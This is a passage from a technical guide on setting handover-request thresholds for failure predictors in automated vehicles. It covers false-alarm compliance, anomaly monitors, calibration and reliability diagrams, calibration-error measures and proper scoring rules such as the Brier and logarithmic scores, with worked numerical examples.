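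Some studies found no clear link between precision and response. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports that participants ignored both reliable and unreliable warnings, and cites simulator studies in which drivers complied at similar rates despite different numbers of false alarms. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* argues for accepting more false alarms because missed events are costly. In its experiment, a system with four false alarms for every miss improved accuracy and performance on a second task.

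These disagreements may partly reflect how many false alarms the participants heard. Weibull and colleagues cite two driving studies that suggest false alarms do little harm as long as they are a minority. Even experiments designed to damage trust use alarms with much higher precision than a realistic failure predictor would have. In *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* (2022), four of the eight requests to the false-alarm group were false. The lowest precision that Manzey and colleagues tested was 10%, while the example predictor has a precision of 3.3% at its best threshold. We can't assume that drivers will keep answering requests at 3.3% precision as they do in a typical takeover experiment.

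### Solving for the threshold and the response together

If e depends on precision, an engineer can't measure it once and put it into the formula, because lowering the threshold adds false alarms, which lower e and so change the best threshold. The engineer can instead estimate e at each possible threshold and compare the total costs.

Suppose the share of requests that drivers answer equals the share that are true, as it did for most of the students in the 1995 experiment. A handover they carry out still averts a failure with probability 0.8. The table shows the saving, in units of h, per 10,000 windows compared with never requesting a handover. The last two columns differ in whether an ignored request costs nothing or as much as a handover.

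| Threshold | Share of requests answered, if matched to precision | Saving if drivers answer every request | Saving with matching, ignored requests free | Saving with matching, ignored requests cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 10% | 7,600 | 760 | 400 |
| 2% | 5.7% | 14,600 | 834 | −486 |
| 0.5% | 3.3% | 16,100 | 527 | −2,278 |

The best threshold is 0.5% if drivers answer every request, 2% if they match and ignoring a request has no cost, and 7% if they match and an ignored request costs as much as a handover. How drivers respond matters more than the threshold here, because matching removes about 95% of the possible saving even at the best threshold.

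Updating the threshold step by step with the formula can give the wrong answer. In the case where ignored requests cost 1, drivers answer 3.3% of requests at a starting threshold of 0.5%. The effective e is therefore 0.8 × 0.033 = 0.026, and the formula gives a new threshold of about 15%. No prediction is that high, so the car stops requesting handovers. It then misses the saving of 400 available at a threshold of 7%, where drivers would answer more requests because there would be fewer false alarms. Comparing totals across all thresholds avoids this error.

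The matching rule is probably too pessimistic for a driver who can check the road and too optimistic for one who ignores the alarm completely. Precisions of 3% to 10% are also outside the range that Bliss and colleagues tested. A manufacturer would need to measure responses over weeks of driving with the real alarm, because a simulator session can't reproduce months of false alarms. With a fallback controller, e doesn't depend on the threshold, because the controller responds the same way however many false alarms came before. However, h may be high if the controller stops the car on a motorway.

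### Thresholds from alarm rates and staffing

Costs are hard to agree on, so engineers often choose a tolerable number of alarms instead. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues took this approach in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) with SelfOracle, an early monitor for simulated self-driving cars. SelfOracle needs no examples of failure. Its main component is an autoencoder, a network trained on normal driving to compress an image and then reconstruct it. The network reconstructs familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the reconstruction error can serve as an anomaly score.

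To set the threshold, Stocco and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the errors from normal driving. They then chose an acceptable false-alarm rate and used the fitted curve to find the error that normal driving would exceed at that rate. In their worked example, the curve has a shape parameter of 15 and a rate parameter of 392, which gives a mean error of 0.038. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is about 0.065. While the car drives, SelfOracle averages the error over several images so that one odd frame doesn't set off the alarm.

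They tested the method in 72 simulations, with three driving programs on three tracks in normal conditions and in darkness, rain, snow and fog. For their most sensitive version, the results were:

| Chosen false-alarm rate | False-alarm rate, normal conditions | False-alarm rate, changed conditions | Failures caught, changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.6% | 11.9% | 77% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 5.2% | 56% |

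At the 5% setting, the gamma distribution closely predicted the false-alarm rate in normal conditions. In changed conditions, the rate was more than double the target at one setting and five times the target at the other. Some increase was to be expected, since the monitor responds to unfamiliar scenes, including those the car can handle. But many of these alarms would seem false to a driver, and a timely response matters most in bad weather.

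Even the intended rate may be too high for a person. SelfOracle's windows last about three seconds, so an hour contains about 1,200. A false-alarm rate of 4.6% would produce around 55 false alarms an hour on an ordinary day, and a rate of 0.2% would produce two or three. Choosing a rate of 5% or 1% also doesn't establish the risk of failure at the threshold, so an engineer can't tell whether alarms near the threshold justify a handover.

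A taxi company with remote operators might base its threshold on how many handovers they can take. Suppose that five operators look after 200 cars and that each handover takes one operator three minutes. Working without a pause, the five could handle 100 an hour. The company might plan for 60 to keep queues short, and set the threshold at the predicted failure probability that was exceeded 60 times an hour across the fleet in earlier drives.

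If that value is 2% instead of 0.5%, the company is acting as though a handover cost four units instead of one. The extra three units are the implied price of an operator's time, which the company can compare with the cost of hiring more operators. A fixed threshold also can't keep the workload steady, because a storm over the city would raise the risk for most of the fleet at once. Cars would then have to wait for an operator at the very time when e depended on a fast response.

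### Whether tuning makes calibration unnecessary

Engineers can also set the threshold without treating the model's output as a probability. They take held-out drives with known outcomes, add up the costs of misses and handovers at each threshold, and choose the one with the lowest total. If this works, calibration seems unnecessary.

This objection is correct for one fixed setting. A transformation that leaves the ranking unchanged, such as the earlier multiplication of outputs by ten, only moves the best threshold, and tuning finds the new one with the same total cost. The tuned threshold is roughly the output at which the observed failure rate passes h/(eL). In effect, the engineer has calibrated the model at that single point, and calibration elsewhere doesn't matter while the costs, the monitors and the cars remain the same.

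The approach becomes harder to use when costs vary by scene. Leaving the lane might cost 1,000 units beside oncoming traffic and 10 in an empty car park. With e = 0.8 and h = 1, the thresholds are 0.125% and 12.5%. The value of e also changes, for instance when a cabin camera detects that the driver is looking down. If the probabilities are calibrated, the car can recalculate the threshold from the formula as conditions change. With an uncalibrated score, engineers have to tune a separate threshold for every combination of scene and driver state. If 100 recorded failures are split across 20 combinations, each threshold is based on an average of five failures.

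Rothblum and Yona describe the same situation in medicine, where one prediction of heart disease may inform decisions about both a mild drug and a risky operation. Some miscalibration is unavoidable, and they derive thresholds that allow for it. The probabilities have to be accurate within each type of scene that gets its own threshold, not just across all driving. Otherwise, a predicted 1% could correspond to an actual failure rate of 0.5% in car parks and 1.5% on fast roads, and the formula would then give the wrong decision in one or both places.

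Combining monitors is another problem for tuned scores. Suppose that one monitor estimates the risk of losing the lane and another the risk of hitting something, and that the two kinds of failure rarely occur together. The total risk is then roughly the sum:

| | Lane monitor | Collision monitor | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window A | 0.40% | 0.05% | 0.45% |
| Window B | 0.10% | 0.50% | 0.60% |

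With a threshold of 0.5%, the car should request a handover only in window B. If the lane monitor's outputs are ten times too high, the totals become 4.05% for A and 1.50% for B, so A looks riskier. The lane monitor still ranks lane risks in the correct order, but no threshold on the sum can select B without A. Engineers could train a third model to combine the two scores, but they would need enough joint data and would have to retrain it whenever either monitor changed.

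A tuned threshold can also fail when a company moves the predictor to another fleet. Suppose the new cars fail in 0.2% of windows instead of 1%, but the windows before a failure look the same as they did in the old fleet. Windows that used to have a 1% risk now have a risk of about 0.2%. If the new cars keep the old threshold of 0.5%, they still request a handover in each of these windows, which costs 1 and saves only 0.4 on average.

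With calibrated probabilities, the correction needs only the two base rates. The engineer converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), and multiplies them by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old, which is about 0.2 here. Alternatively, the engineer can keep the outputs as they are and raise the threshold from 0.5% to about 2.5%, which has the same effect. An uncalibrated score can't be converted this way, so the engineer has to wait until the new fleet has recorded enough failures to tune the threshold again. If the new cars also have different cameras or driving software, the windows before a failure may no longer look the same, and even the calibrated predictor needs new data.

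## Drawing and reading a reliability diagram near the threshold

With the costs in the earlier example, the car should request a handover at a predicted failure probability of 0.5%. A reliability diagram can show whether predictions near that value match the observed failure frequencies. The usual diagram fits everything below 10% into one corner, so an engineer has to draw it differently to examine predictions near 0.5%.

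### From predictions to points

The engineer sorts the test windows by predicted failure probability and divides them into bins, then plots one point per bin, with the mean prediction on the horizontal axis and the observed failure frequency on the vertical axis. If the predictor is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation.

Suppose that a new version of the example predictor gives these results on 10,000 windows with 100 failures:

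| Predictions in the bin | Windows | Mean prediction | Failures expected | Failures observed | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | 6,000 | 0.03% | 1.8 | 6 | 0.10% |
| 0.1% to 0.5% | 2,000 | 0.25% | 5 | 16 | 0.80% |
| 0.5% to 2% | 1,200 | 1.0% | 12 | 18 | 1.5% |
| 2% to 10% | 500 | 5.0% | 25 | 25 | 5.0% |
| Above 10% | 300 | 20% | 60 | 35 | 11.7% |

Points above the diagonal mean that the predictor underestimates the risk, as it does here for predictions below 2%, and points below the diagonal mean that it overestimates the risk, as it does for predictions above 10%. Mao and colleagues' racing-car network showed the same pattern. Here the two errors nearly cancel, with 103.8 failures predicted and 100 observed, so an engineer who compared only the totals would miss them.

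The harmful error is the underestimate for predictions between 0.1% and 0.5%. The car requests no handover in these 2,000 windows, but 0.8% of them end in failure, which is above the break-even point. Requesting a handover in every one would add 2,000 units of loss and prevent 16 × 200 = 3,200. The overestimate for predictions above 10% is far larger in percentage points but changes no decision, because a risk of 11.7% also justifies a handover.

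### Equal-width and equal-count bins

The bins in the table have an edge at the threshold and become narrower towards zero. Bins of equal width and bins with equal numbers of windows are more common, and these two choices give quite different diagrams for the same predictor.

With ten bins of equal width, the lowest bin runs from 0% to 10% and holds 9,700 of the 10,000 windows. Its mean prediction is 0.45% and its observed frequency is 0.67%. On axes that run to 100%, this point appears to lie on the diagonal, so the diagram shows no problem near the threshold. The other 300 windows are scattered over the remaining nine bins, where the diagram shows a noisy overestimate.

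Ten bins of 1,000 windows each work better because two of them cover the range from 0.1% to 0.5% and, with about eight failures each, reveal the underestimate. But six bins lie below 0.1% and have about one failure each, which is too few to check the predictions there. The top bin combines predictions from just under 2% to the maximum and contains at least 60 of the 100 failures.

Even a slight change in the number of bins can alter a reliability diagram. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, drew reliability diagrams for 86 daily rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger. For one forecasting method, the diagrams with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins differed drastically, and the ten-bin diagram had a sharp spike at a prediction of about 25%, where a bin held very few forecasts. In a follow-up with the same main title, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues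 (2023) quote other researchers' warning that the choice of bins "enables the analyst to fudge results". An engineer can reduce this risk by fixing the bin edges before looking at the outcomes.

### Letting an algorithm choose the bins

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan's CORP method produces a reliability diagram without requiring a choice of bins. It assumes that the true failure frequency never falls as the predicted probability rises, and finds the non-decreasing curve that best fits the observed outcomes. The pool-adjacent-violators (PAV) algorithm computes this curve by taking the predictions in order of probability and averaging the outcomes of neighbours wherever the failure frequency would otherwise fall.

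Here is the algorithm applied to eight windows, with risks much higher than a real car's to keep the example short. The column headings are the predicted risks, and 1 means a failure.

| Step | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start with the outcomes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average 10% and 20% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average 30% and 40% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
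| Average 30% to 60% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| Average 10% to 60% | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |

The window at 10% failed and the one at 20% didn't, so the algorithm gives both their average, 0.5. It does the same at 30% and 40%. The window at 60% didn't fail, so its value of 0 is lower than the 0.5 before it, and the algorithm gives the windows at 30%, 40% and 60% their average, 0.33. This is lower than the 0.5 at 10% and 20%, so the algorithm averages all five windows. Two of the five failed, so each gets the value 0.4. No value is now lower than the one before it, and the algorithm stops.

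The CORP diagram plots these final values against the original predictions. Its flat section from 10% to 60% is in effect a bin with a failure frequency of 40%. The values of 0 and 1 at the ends depend on only one or two windows, so they are unreliable. The fitted curve can also correct the predictions, a use known as isotonic regression.

In simulations, Dimitriadis and colleagues found that CORP estimated the true frequencies more accurately than 5, 10 or 50 fixed bins, or several versions of equal-count bins, at every sample size they tried. But even the rarest events they simulated happened in about one case in five, so the advantage may differ for failures that occur in one window in 100. CORP would also hide a real fall in the failure rate as the predicted probability rises. If windows predicted at 3% failed less often than windows predicted at 1%, perhaps because the predictor overestimates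 risk in harmless rain, CORP would draw a flat line through both. A plot with ordinary bins can reveal such a fall.

### Consistency bands

Chance alone moves the curve some distance from the diagonal, and a consistency band shows how much to expect. A simulation treats every prediction as correct and draws an outcome for each window, so a window with a prediction of 1% fails with a probability of 1%. It then runs PAV on the simulated outcomes to produce a curve. After perhaps 1,000 repetitions, a 90% band covers the middle 90% of the simulated curves at each prediction. Where the real curve lies outside the band, chance is unlikely to explain its distance from the diagonal.

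If the predictions in the bin from 0.1% to 0.5% were correct, its 2,000 windows would contain five failures on average, and usually between two and nine. The test found 16, which would happen less than once in 10,000 tests if the predictions were correct. With an eighth as much data, the same error would produce two failures where 0.6 were expected, which is within the band. A curve inside the band may therefore mean only that the test was too small to detect an error.

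Unlike a consistency band, a confidence band surrounds the observed curve and shows which true frequencies are compatible with the data. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues use consistency bands by default in their 2023 paper because they first need to establish whether the predictor might be calibrated. For a handover threshold, the confidence band is at least as useful, because an engineer also needs to know whether the true frequency in a bin could be on the other side of 0.5% from the observed frequency.

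### Diagrams for rare failures

On a diagram with linear axes ten centimetres wide, a prediction of 0.5% lies half a millimetre from the corner. Logarithmic axes spread out these small predictions by giving every factor of ten the same space. With both axes running from 0.01% to 100%, the point for predictions between 0.1% and 0.5% is visibly above the diagonal, at a distance that shows failures are about three times as frequent as predicted. A histogram below the diagram shows how many windows each part of the curve is based on.

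A logarithmic axis can't show a frequency of zero, so a bin without failures needs an upper limit on its failure rate instead. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how many failure-free miles would demonstrate an autonomous vehicle's reliability, and the same formula applies here. If a share F of windows fails, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent windows is (1 − F)ⁿ. For F = 0.5%, this drops below 5% at 598 windows, so about 600 windows without a failure are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.5%.

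Measuring the failure rate takes much more data. In the original example, 15 of the 1,500 windows with a prediction of 1% failed. The estimated failure rate is therefore 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6% to 1.6%.

The precision depends almost entirely on the number of failures. Kalra and Paddock show that the 95% margin of error, as a share of the estimate, is about 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of failures:

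| Failures observed | Margin of error | Windows needed at a failure rate of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | ±51% | 3,000 |
| 96 | ±20% | 19,200 |
| 384 | ±10% | 76,800 |

The approximation is poor below about 30 failures, where an exact interval is better. By this approximation, an engineer who wants to know the failure rate near the threshold to within 20% needs about 100 failures with predictions close to 0.5%. The example has 100 failures in total, but only 34 of them have predictions between 0.1% and 2%. Treating that range as one bin would reduce the margin to ±34%, but it would also mix windows that should trigger a handover with windows that shouldn't.

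Fewer failures can be enough to decide which side of the threshold a bin belongs on. For the 16 failures in 2,000 windows, the 95% interval is about 0.49% to 1.3%. The mean prediction of 0.25% is below this interval, so the predictor is underestimating the risk there. Almost all of the interval is above the 0.5% threshold, so handovers in these windows would probably be worthwhile.

### Windows from the same drive

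All of these intervals assume that the windows are independent, a limitation Dimitriadis and colleagues also note for their bands. Windows from one drive are not independent when several precede the same event, as in *BATON*, or when bad weather raises the risk for an hour.

Suppose the 15 failing windows in the 1% group come from three separate failures, with five windows before each. The estimate is still 1%, but it depends on only three events, so its interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%. Treating every window as independent gives a narrower interval of about 0.6% to 1.6%. An engineer using that interval could reject a good predictor or approve a bad one because one failure did or did not occur.

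Resampling whole drives gives a more realistic interval. If the log has 200 drives, the analyst draws 200 of them at random with replacement, so some drives appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst keeps all the windows from each selected drive, redraws the reliability curve, and repeats the process perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the curves' values at each predicted probability forms a confidence band. If a few drivers account for many of the drives, the analyst should resample drivers instead.

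Resampling can't make up for too few failures. If the failures in the 1% group come from only three of the 200 drives, about 5% of the random selections contain none of those drives, so the lower end of the 95% interval is zero. The engineer should then collect more drives with failures, because additional windows from the same drives would hardly help.

An average over all drivers can also hide differences between them. Barreñada, Campo and colleagues (2025), in *Clustered Flexible Calibration Plots For Binary Outcomes Using Random Effects Modeling*, studied the same problem across hospitals, using a model that predicts whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Their data covered 2,489 patients in 17 hospitals, which they combined into 14 groups. The share of malignant tumours in a group ranged from 16% to 72%. They fitted calibration curves that account for differences between hospitals,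 and drew a confidence interval for the average curve and a prediction interval for the curve at a new hospital.

Likewise, a car maker's average curve might lie close to the diagonal while the predictor underestimates the risk for one driver and overestimates it for another. The prediction interval indicates how far off the predictor could be for the next customer. Most single drives contain too few failures for a curve of their own, so this analysis is more practical for cities or vehicle types. However, Barreñada and colleagues found that, when samples were small, an ordinary curve that ignored the hospitals had a similar calibration error to one that accounted for them.

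### Expected and maximum calibration error

Engineers often summarise a reliability diagram in one number. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance between the points and the diagonal, weighted by the number of windows in each bin. If bin b has n_b of the N windows, a mean prediction p_b and an observed frequency o_b, then

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |o_b − p_b|.

The maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest distance for any bin, max |o_b − p_b|. The new version of the predictor has an ECE of 0.46 percentage points, the sum of 0.04, 0.11, 0.06, 0 and 0.25 points from the five bins. Its MCE is 8.3 points.

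Both numbers are misleading here. More than half of the ECE, and all of the MCE, comes from the 300 windows above 10%, where the error changes no decision. Bins with very few windows can also distort the MCE. If a bin held only one window, with a prediction of 85%, and that window ended safely, the MCE would be 85 points. *Socrates Loss* (2026), which proposes a method for training calibrated classifiers, leaves the MCE out of its tests for this reason.

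The ECE of 0.46 points is small partly because failures are rare. Even a predictor that outputs zero for every window, and so misses all 100 failures, has an ECE of just 1 point. Easy driving lowers the ECE further. If the engineer adds 90,000 windows from empty motorways, with correct predictions close to zero, the ECE falls from 0.46 to about 0.05 points, although the predictor is no better on the original roads. A low ECE can therefore accompany a large increase in false alarms or misses.

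The ECE also depends on the bins. Putting all 10,000 windows in one bin lowers it to 0.04 points because the errors cancel. If each window had its own bin, even the perfectly calibrated predictor from the original example would have an ECE of about 1.9 points, since each outcome is 0 or 1 and never equals a prediction of 4%.

Less extreme choices have the same bias. If 0.5% is the correct prediction for 1,000 windows, the expected number of failures is five, but the actual number differs from five by about 1.8 on average because of chance. The ECE counts these differences as errors, whatever their direction, so it tends to be too high when bins contain few failures. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) distinguishes the true calibration error, defined for the whole population, from the ECE, which estimates it from a sample.

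*Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) proves that better binning can't fully solve the estimation problem. When a predictor can output any value between 0 and 1, the true failure frequency could jump between neighbouring values, and no finite sample can rule this out. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proposes a rank-based estimate and reports that it is closer to the true error than binned estimates. This may make the ECE easier to measure, but because the ECE averages over all windows, it would still give little weight to the few near the threshold.

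### Measuring calibration around the threshold

Rossellini and colleagues suggest a measure better suited to threshold decisions, the cutoff calibration error. It is the largest difference between the observed and expected numbers of failures in any interval of predictions, divided by the total number of windows. An interval can contain many predictions, so brief jumps between neighbouring values matter less and the measure is easier to estimate than the ECE.

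For the new predictor, the most useful intervals are those on either side of the threshold:

| Predictions | Failures expected | Failures observed | Difference as a share of all windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5% | 6.8 | 22 | 0.15% |
| Above 0.5% | 97 | 78 | 0.19% |

The first row shows that failures without a handover request are more than three times as frequent as predicted. The overall measure is less informative. The largest difference among intervals that follow the bin edges is 0.25%, and it comes from the predictions above 10%.

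A small cutoff calibration error limits the losses from poor decisions. Rossellini and colleagues prove that recalibrating with any non-decreasing function can't reduce the expected loss by more than twice this error, and *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) finds a similar link. Rossellini and colleagues set the cost of a false alarm equal to the threshold, so with a threshold of 0.5% and an error of 0.25%, the limit is one handover cost per window, or 10,000 units over the test. The actual avoidable loss in the example is about 1,200 units, so the limit, though valid, is too loose to help much at such a low threshold.

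Their bound on the sampling error is looser still. For 10,000 independent windows, it places the estimate within about 22 percentage points of the true value with 95% confidence, although only 1% of windows fail. The real error is probably much smaller, because the bound has to hold for any predictor and any data. Resampling whole drives would give a more useful figure.

Another option is to measure errors relative to the predicted risk. Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, propose the calibrated size ratio, which they designed for a classifier's confidence in its chosen class. In windows without a handover request, the car in effect predicts safety with confidence 1 − p, where p is the predicted failure probability. The ratio is then the sum of 1/p over those windows that failed, divided by the total number of those windows. If the predictor is calibrated,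 a window with prediction p fails with probability p and adds 1/p to the sum when it does, so the ratio averages 1.

If every window below 0.5% had the mean prediction of its bin, the ratio for the new predictor would be (6/0.0003 + 16/0.0025)/8,000 = 3.3. This shows the underestimate much more clearly than an ECE of 0.46 points does. But one more failure, in a window with a prediction of 0.001%, would raise the ratio by 12.5. A wrongly labelled disengagement could have the same effect, so an engineer should examine the individual failures behind a high value.

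A test at one threshold can miss an error close to it. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) analyses V-calibration error, which compares failure rates with the threshold. At 0.5%, the new predictor passes this comparison on both sides, because 0.275% of the windows below the threshold fail and 3.9% of those above it do. The 6,000 very safe windows keep the lower group's average below 0.5%, even though the other 2,000 fail at 0.8%. To find this kind of error, the engineer needs at least one narrow bin just below the threshold, with enough separate failures to measure its failure rate.

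## Scoring failure probabilities with proper scoring rules

A reliability diagram shows where a predictor's probabilities are wrong, and a ROC curve shows how well it ranks windows by risk. If one predictor is better calibrated and another ranks better, neither plot shows which is better overall. A scoring rule combines both qualities in one number. It assigns each window a penalty based on the predicted failure probability x and the outcome y, which is 1 for a failure and 0 for a safe window. The predictor's score is the average penalty over all test windows, so a lower score is better.

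A scoring rule is proper if predicting the true probability gives the lowest expected penalty, and strictly proper if every other prediction gives a higher one. Under an improper rule, an engineer can improve a predictor's score by making its probabilities less accurate.

### Two proper scores and an improper one

The Brier score uses the squared error, (x − y)². If a window fails with probability p, the expected penalty is

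p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p).

If the true probability of failure is p and the system predicts x, the expected Brier score is (x − p)² + p(1 − p). The prediction affects only the first term, which is zero at x = p and positive everywhere else, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

The logarithmic score is −ln x after a failure and −ln(1 − x) after a safe window. Its expected value is −p ln x − (1 − p) ln(1 − x), and the slope of that is (x − p)/(x(1 − x)). The slope is negative when x is below p and positive when x is above it, so the minimum is again at x = p.

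The absolute error, |x − y|, looks like a reasonable alternative, but its expected value is

p(1 − x) + (1 − p)x = p + (1 − 2p)x.

The expected absolute error rises with the predicted probability x whenever the true failure probability p is below 50%, so predicting zero minimizes it for any rare failure. On the 10,000 windows from the earlier examples, the well-calibrated predictor has a mean absolute error of 0.0188, while one that always outputs zero has 0.0100. An engineer who chose by absolute error would therefore install the predictor that never requests a handover.

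Measures of ranking have a different weakness, because they ignore the size of the probabilities. Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei (2024), in *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts*, simulated events with known probabilities of up to 50%. They compared forecasts that gave the true probability, half of it, double it, or the true probability with random noise:

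| Forecast | Area under precision-recall curve | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.275 | 0.100 |
| Halved | 0.275 | 0.106 |
| Doubled | 0.275 | 0.125 |
| With noise | 0.224 | 0.108 |

The main measure in *BATON* is the area under the precision-recall curve, which can't distinguish between the top three rows. The Brier score ranks the true probabilities first.

### Splitting the Brier score

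When a predictor outputs only a few different values, its Brier score splits exactly into three parts. Suppose that n_g of the N windows have the prediction x_g, that a share o_g of them fail, and that the base rate is r. Then

Brier score = Σ (n_g/N)(o_g − x_g)² − Σ (n_g/N)(o_g − r)² + r(1 − r).

The three parts of the Brier score are miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty. Miscalibration is the average squared distance from the diagonal of the reliability diagram. Discrimination measures how far the failure rate in each group of predictions differs from the base rate, and it lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, so it is the same for every predictor tested on the same windows.

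Here is the calculation for the version of the example predictor with all its outputs multiplied by ten:

| Prediction | Windows | Observed frequency | n_g(o_g − x_g)² | n_g(o_g − r)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 400 | 10% | 324.0 | 3.24 |
| 40% | 1,000 | 4% | 129.6 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 1,500 | 1% | 12.2 | 0.00 |
| 0.7% | 7,100 | 0.07% | 0.3 | 0.61 |
| Sum divided by 10,000 | | | 0.0466 | 0.0005 |

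Uncertainty is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, so the inflated predictor's Brier score is 0.0466 − 0.0005 + 0.0099 = 0.0560. The original predictor has the same discrimination and uncertainty but no miscalibration, so it scores 0.0094. A predictor that outputs 1% for every window has no miscalibration or discrimination and scores 0.0099. The inflated predictor therefore scores far worse than the constant one, even though it ranks the windows well.

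This also happens with real forecasts. Among the rain forecasts for Niamey that Dimitriadis and colleagues analysed, those from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 a constant forecast would have scored. The Centre's forecasts had the second-best discrimination of the four methods, at 0.044, but their miscalibration of 0.066 outweighed it. Correcting the probabilities could have lowered the score to about 0.200 at best, so the forecasts were worth correcting.

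Most failure predictors output a different value for almost every window. In that case, the CORP curve can supply the observed frequencies for a similar split of any proper score. Because CORP fits the curve to the same outcomes it evaluates, it can overstate both miscalibration and discrimination when there are few failures.

### Skill scores for rare failures

If one window in 1,000 fails, a predictor that outputs 0.1% every time has a Brier score of 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.001. That is close to the perfect score of 0, even though the predictor's output doesn't show which windows are more likely to fail. A predictor that always outputs zero has a score only 0.000001 higher.

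A skill score corrects for this by comparing the predictor with a constant forecast of the base rate:

skill = 1 − (Brier score)/(r(1 − r)).

A perfect predictor has a skill of 100%, the constant forecast has 0%, and anything worse than the constant forecast has negative skill. Dimitriadis and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.144 for the best of four solar-flare forecasts they compared, on days when flares had a base rate of about 30%. That forecast has a skill of about 32%, while the example predictor has only 4.8%, despite its much lower Brier score of 0.0094.

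The example predictor is useful despite its skill of 4.8%, because its handovers cut the total cost by almost two-thirds with the costs used earlier. Its skill is low because its highest output is 10%, and a predictor needs outputs close to 0% and 100% to approach a skill of 100%.

The constant forecast can also be too easy to beat. A predictor that has learned only that country roads are riskier than motorways would have positive skill on data from both. Loveday and colleagues therefore added a stricter reference for their thunderstorm forecasts, the long-term storm frequency for each place and day of the year. For a car, the equivalent would be a table of past failure rates by road type and weather. If a predictor scores no better than this table, its camera data add nothing to a forecast based on road type and weather alone.

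### Failures with a very low predicted probability

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most when a window fails despite a predicted probability close to zero:

| Prediction before a failure | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 4.6 |
| 0.01% | 0.9998 | 9.2 |
| 0% | 1 | Infinite |

The logarithmic score is much better than the Brier score at revealing underestimates of small risks. The Brier penalty can't exceed 1, so it barely distinguishes a prediction of 0.01% from one of 1%, even though a car with a handover threshold of 0.5% would request a handover only if the prediction were 1%. If a group of windows has a true risk of 1% and the predictor outputs 0.01% for all of them, the group's expected Brier score is 1% higher than with the correct prediction, while its expected logarithmic score is about 65% higher.

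However, a single failure can dominate the logarithmic score. Dimitriadis and colleagues also compared 17 forecasts of stronger flares, which occurred on 3.5% of days. The forecast with the best Brier score had an infinite logarithmic score because it only output 0% or 100% and was sometimes wrong. They quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who considered it unacceptable to treat a forecast as unforgivable for giving a very improbable event zero probability.

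For a handover system, it seems reasonable to penalise a predictor severely for ruling out a failure that then happens, provided the failure was real. A wrongly labelled disengagement would incur the same penalty, so engineers should check the labels, as with the calibrated size ratio. They can also limit the penalty by setting a minimum predicted probability, such as 0.01%, for every predictor before the test.

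### How the Brier score weights thresholds

The Brier score is also an average of decision penalties across thresholds. For a threshold θ, the elementary score assigns a penalty of 2θ to a false alarm, 2(1 − θ) to a miss, and 0 to a correct decision. At θ = 0.5%, the penalty for a miss is 199 times that for a false alarm, as in the earlier example.

Adding up these costs over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives the two Brier penalties. A safe window with prediction x causes a false alarm at every threshold below x, so its penalty is the integral of 2θ from 0 to x, which is x². A failing window with prediction x is a miss at every threshold from x upwards, so its penalty is the integral of 2(1 − θ) from x to 1, which is (1 − x)².

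The Brier score therefore gives every threshold equal weight, whether or not anyone would use it. Half of the weight goes to thresholds above 50%, which make sense only if a handover before a failure prevents less than twice the loss that the handover itself causes. Thresholds between 0.25% and 1% get 0.75% of the weight. The logarithmic score divides the elementary score by 2θ(1 − θ) before summing over thresholds, so ranges that span the same ratio of odds get equal weight. The range from 0.25% to 1% then counts about as much as the range from 50% to 80%.

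### When the best overall score hides the worse predictor

Suppose a competing predictor is very good at recognising one kind of failure, losing the lane markings in heavy spray. It outputs 80% for 50 windows, of which 40 fail. It can't tell the other 9,950 windows apart, so it outputs 0.6% for all of them, and 60 fail. Both this spray predictor and the original predictor are well calibrated.

The spray predictor has a better Brier score than the example predictor (0.0068 against 0.0094), with a skill of 32% against 4.8%. Its logarithmic score is also better, but by a smaller margin (0.039 against 0.042). With a threshold of 0.5%, however, it triggers a handover request in every window. The resulting 9,900 false alarms make its loss 9,900 units higher than a perfect predictor's. The example predictor has 2,805 false alarms and five misses, so its loss is 2,805 + 5 × 199 = 3,800 units higher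 than a perfect predictor's.

A Murphy diagram makes this reversal visible by plotting the mean elementary score against the threshold. Some of the values for the two predictors are:

| Threshold | Example predictor | Spray predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 0.0024 | 0.0050 |
| 0.5% | 0.0038 | 0.0099 |
| 2% | 0.0092 | 0.0118 |
| 5% | 0.0150 | 0.0115 |
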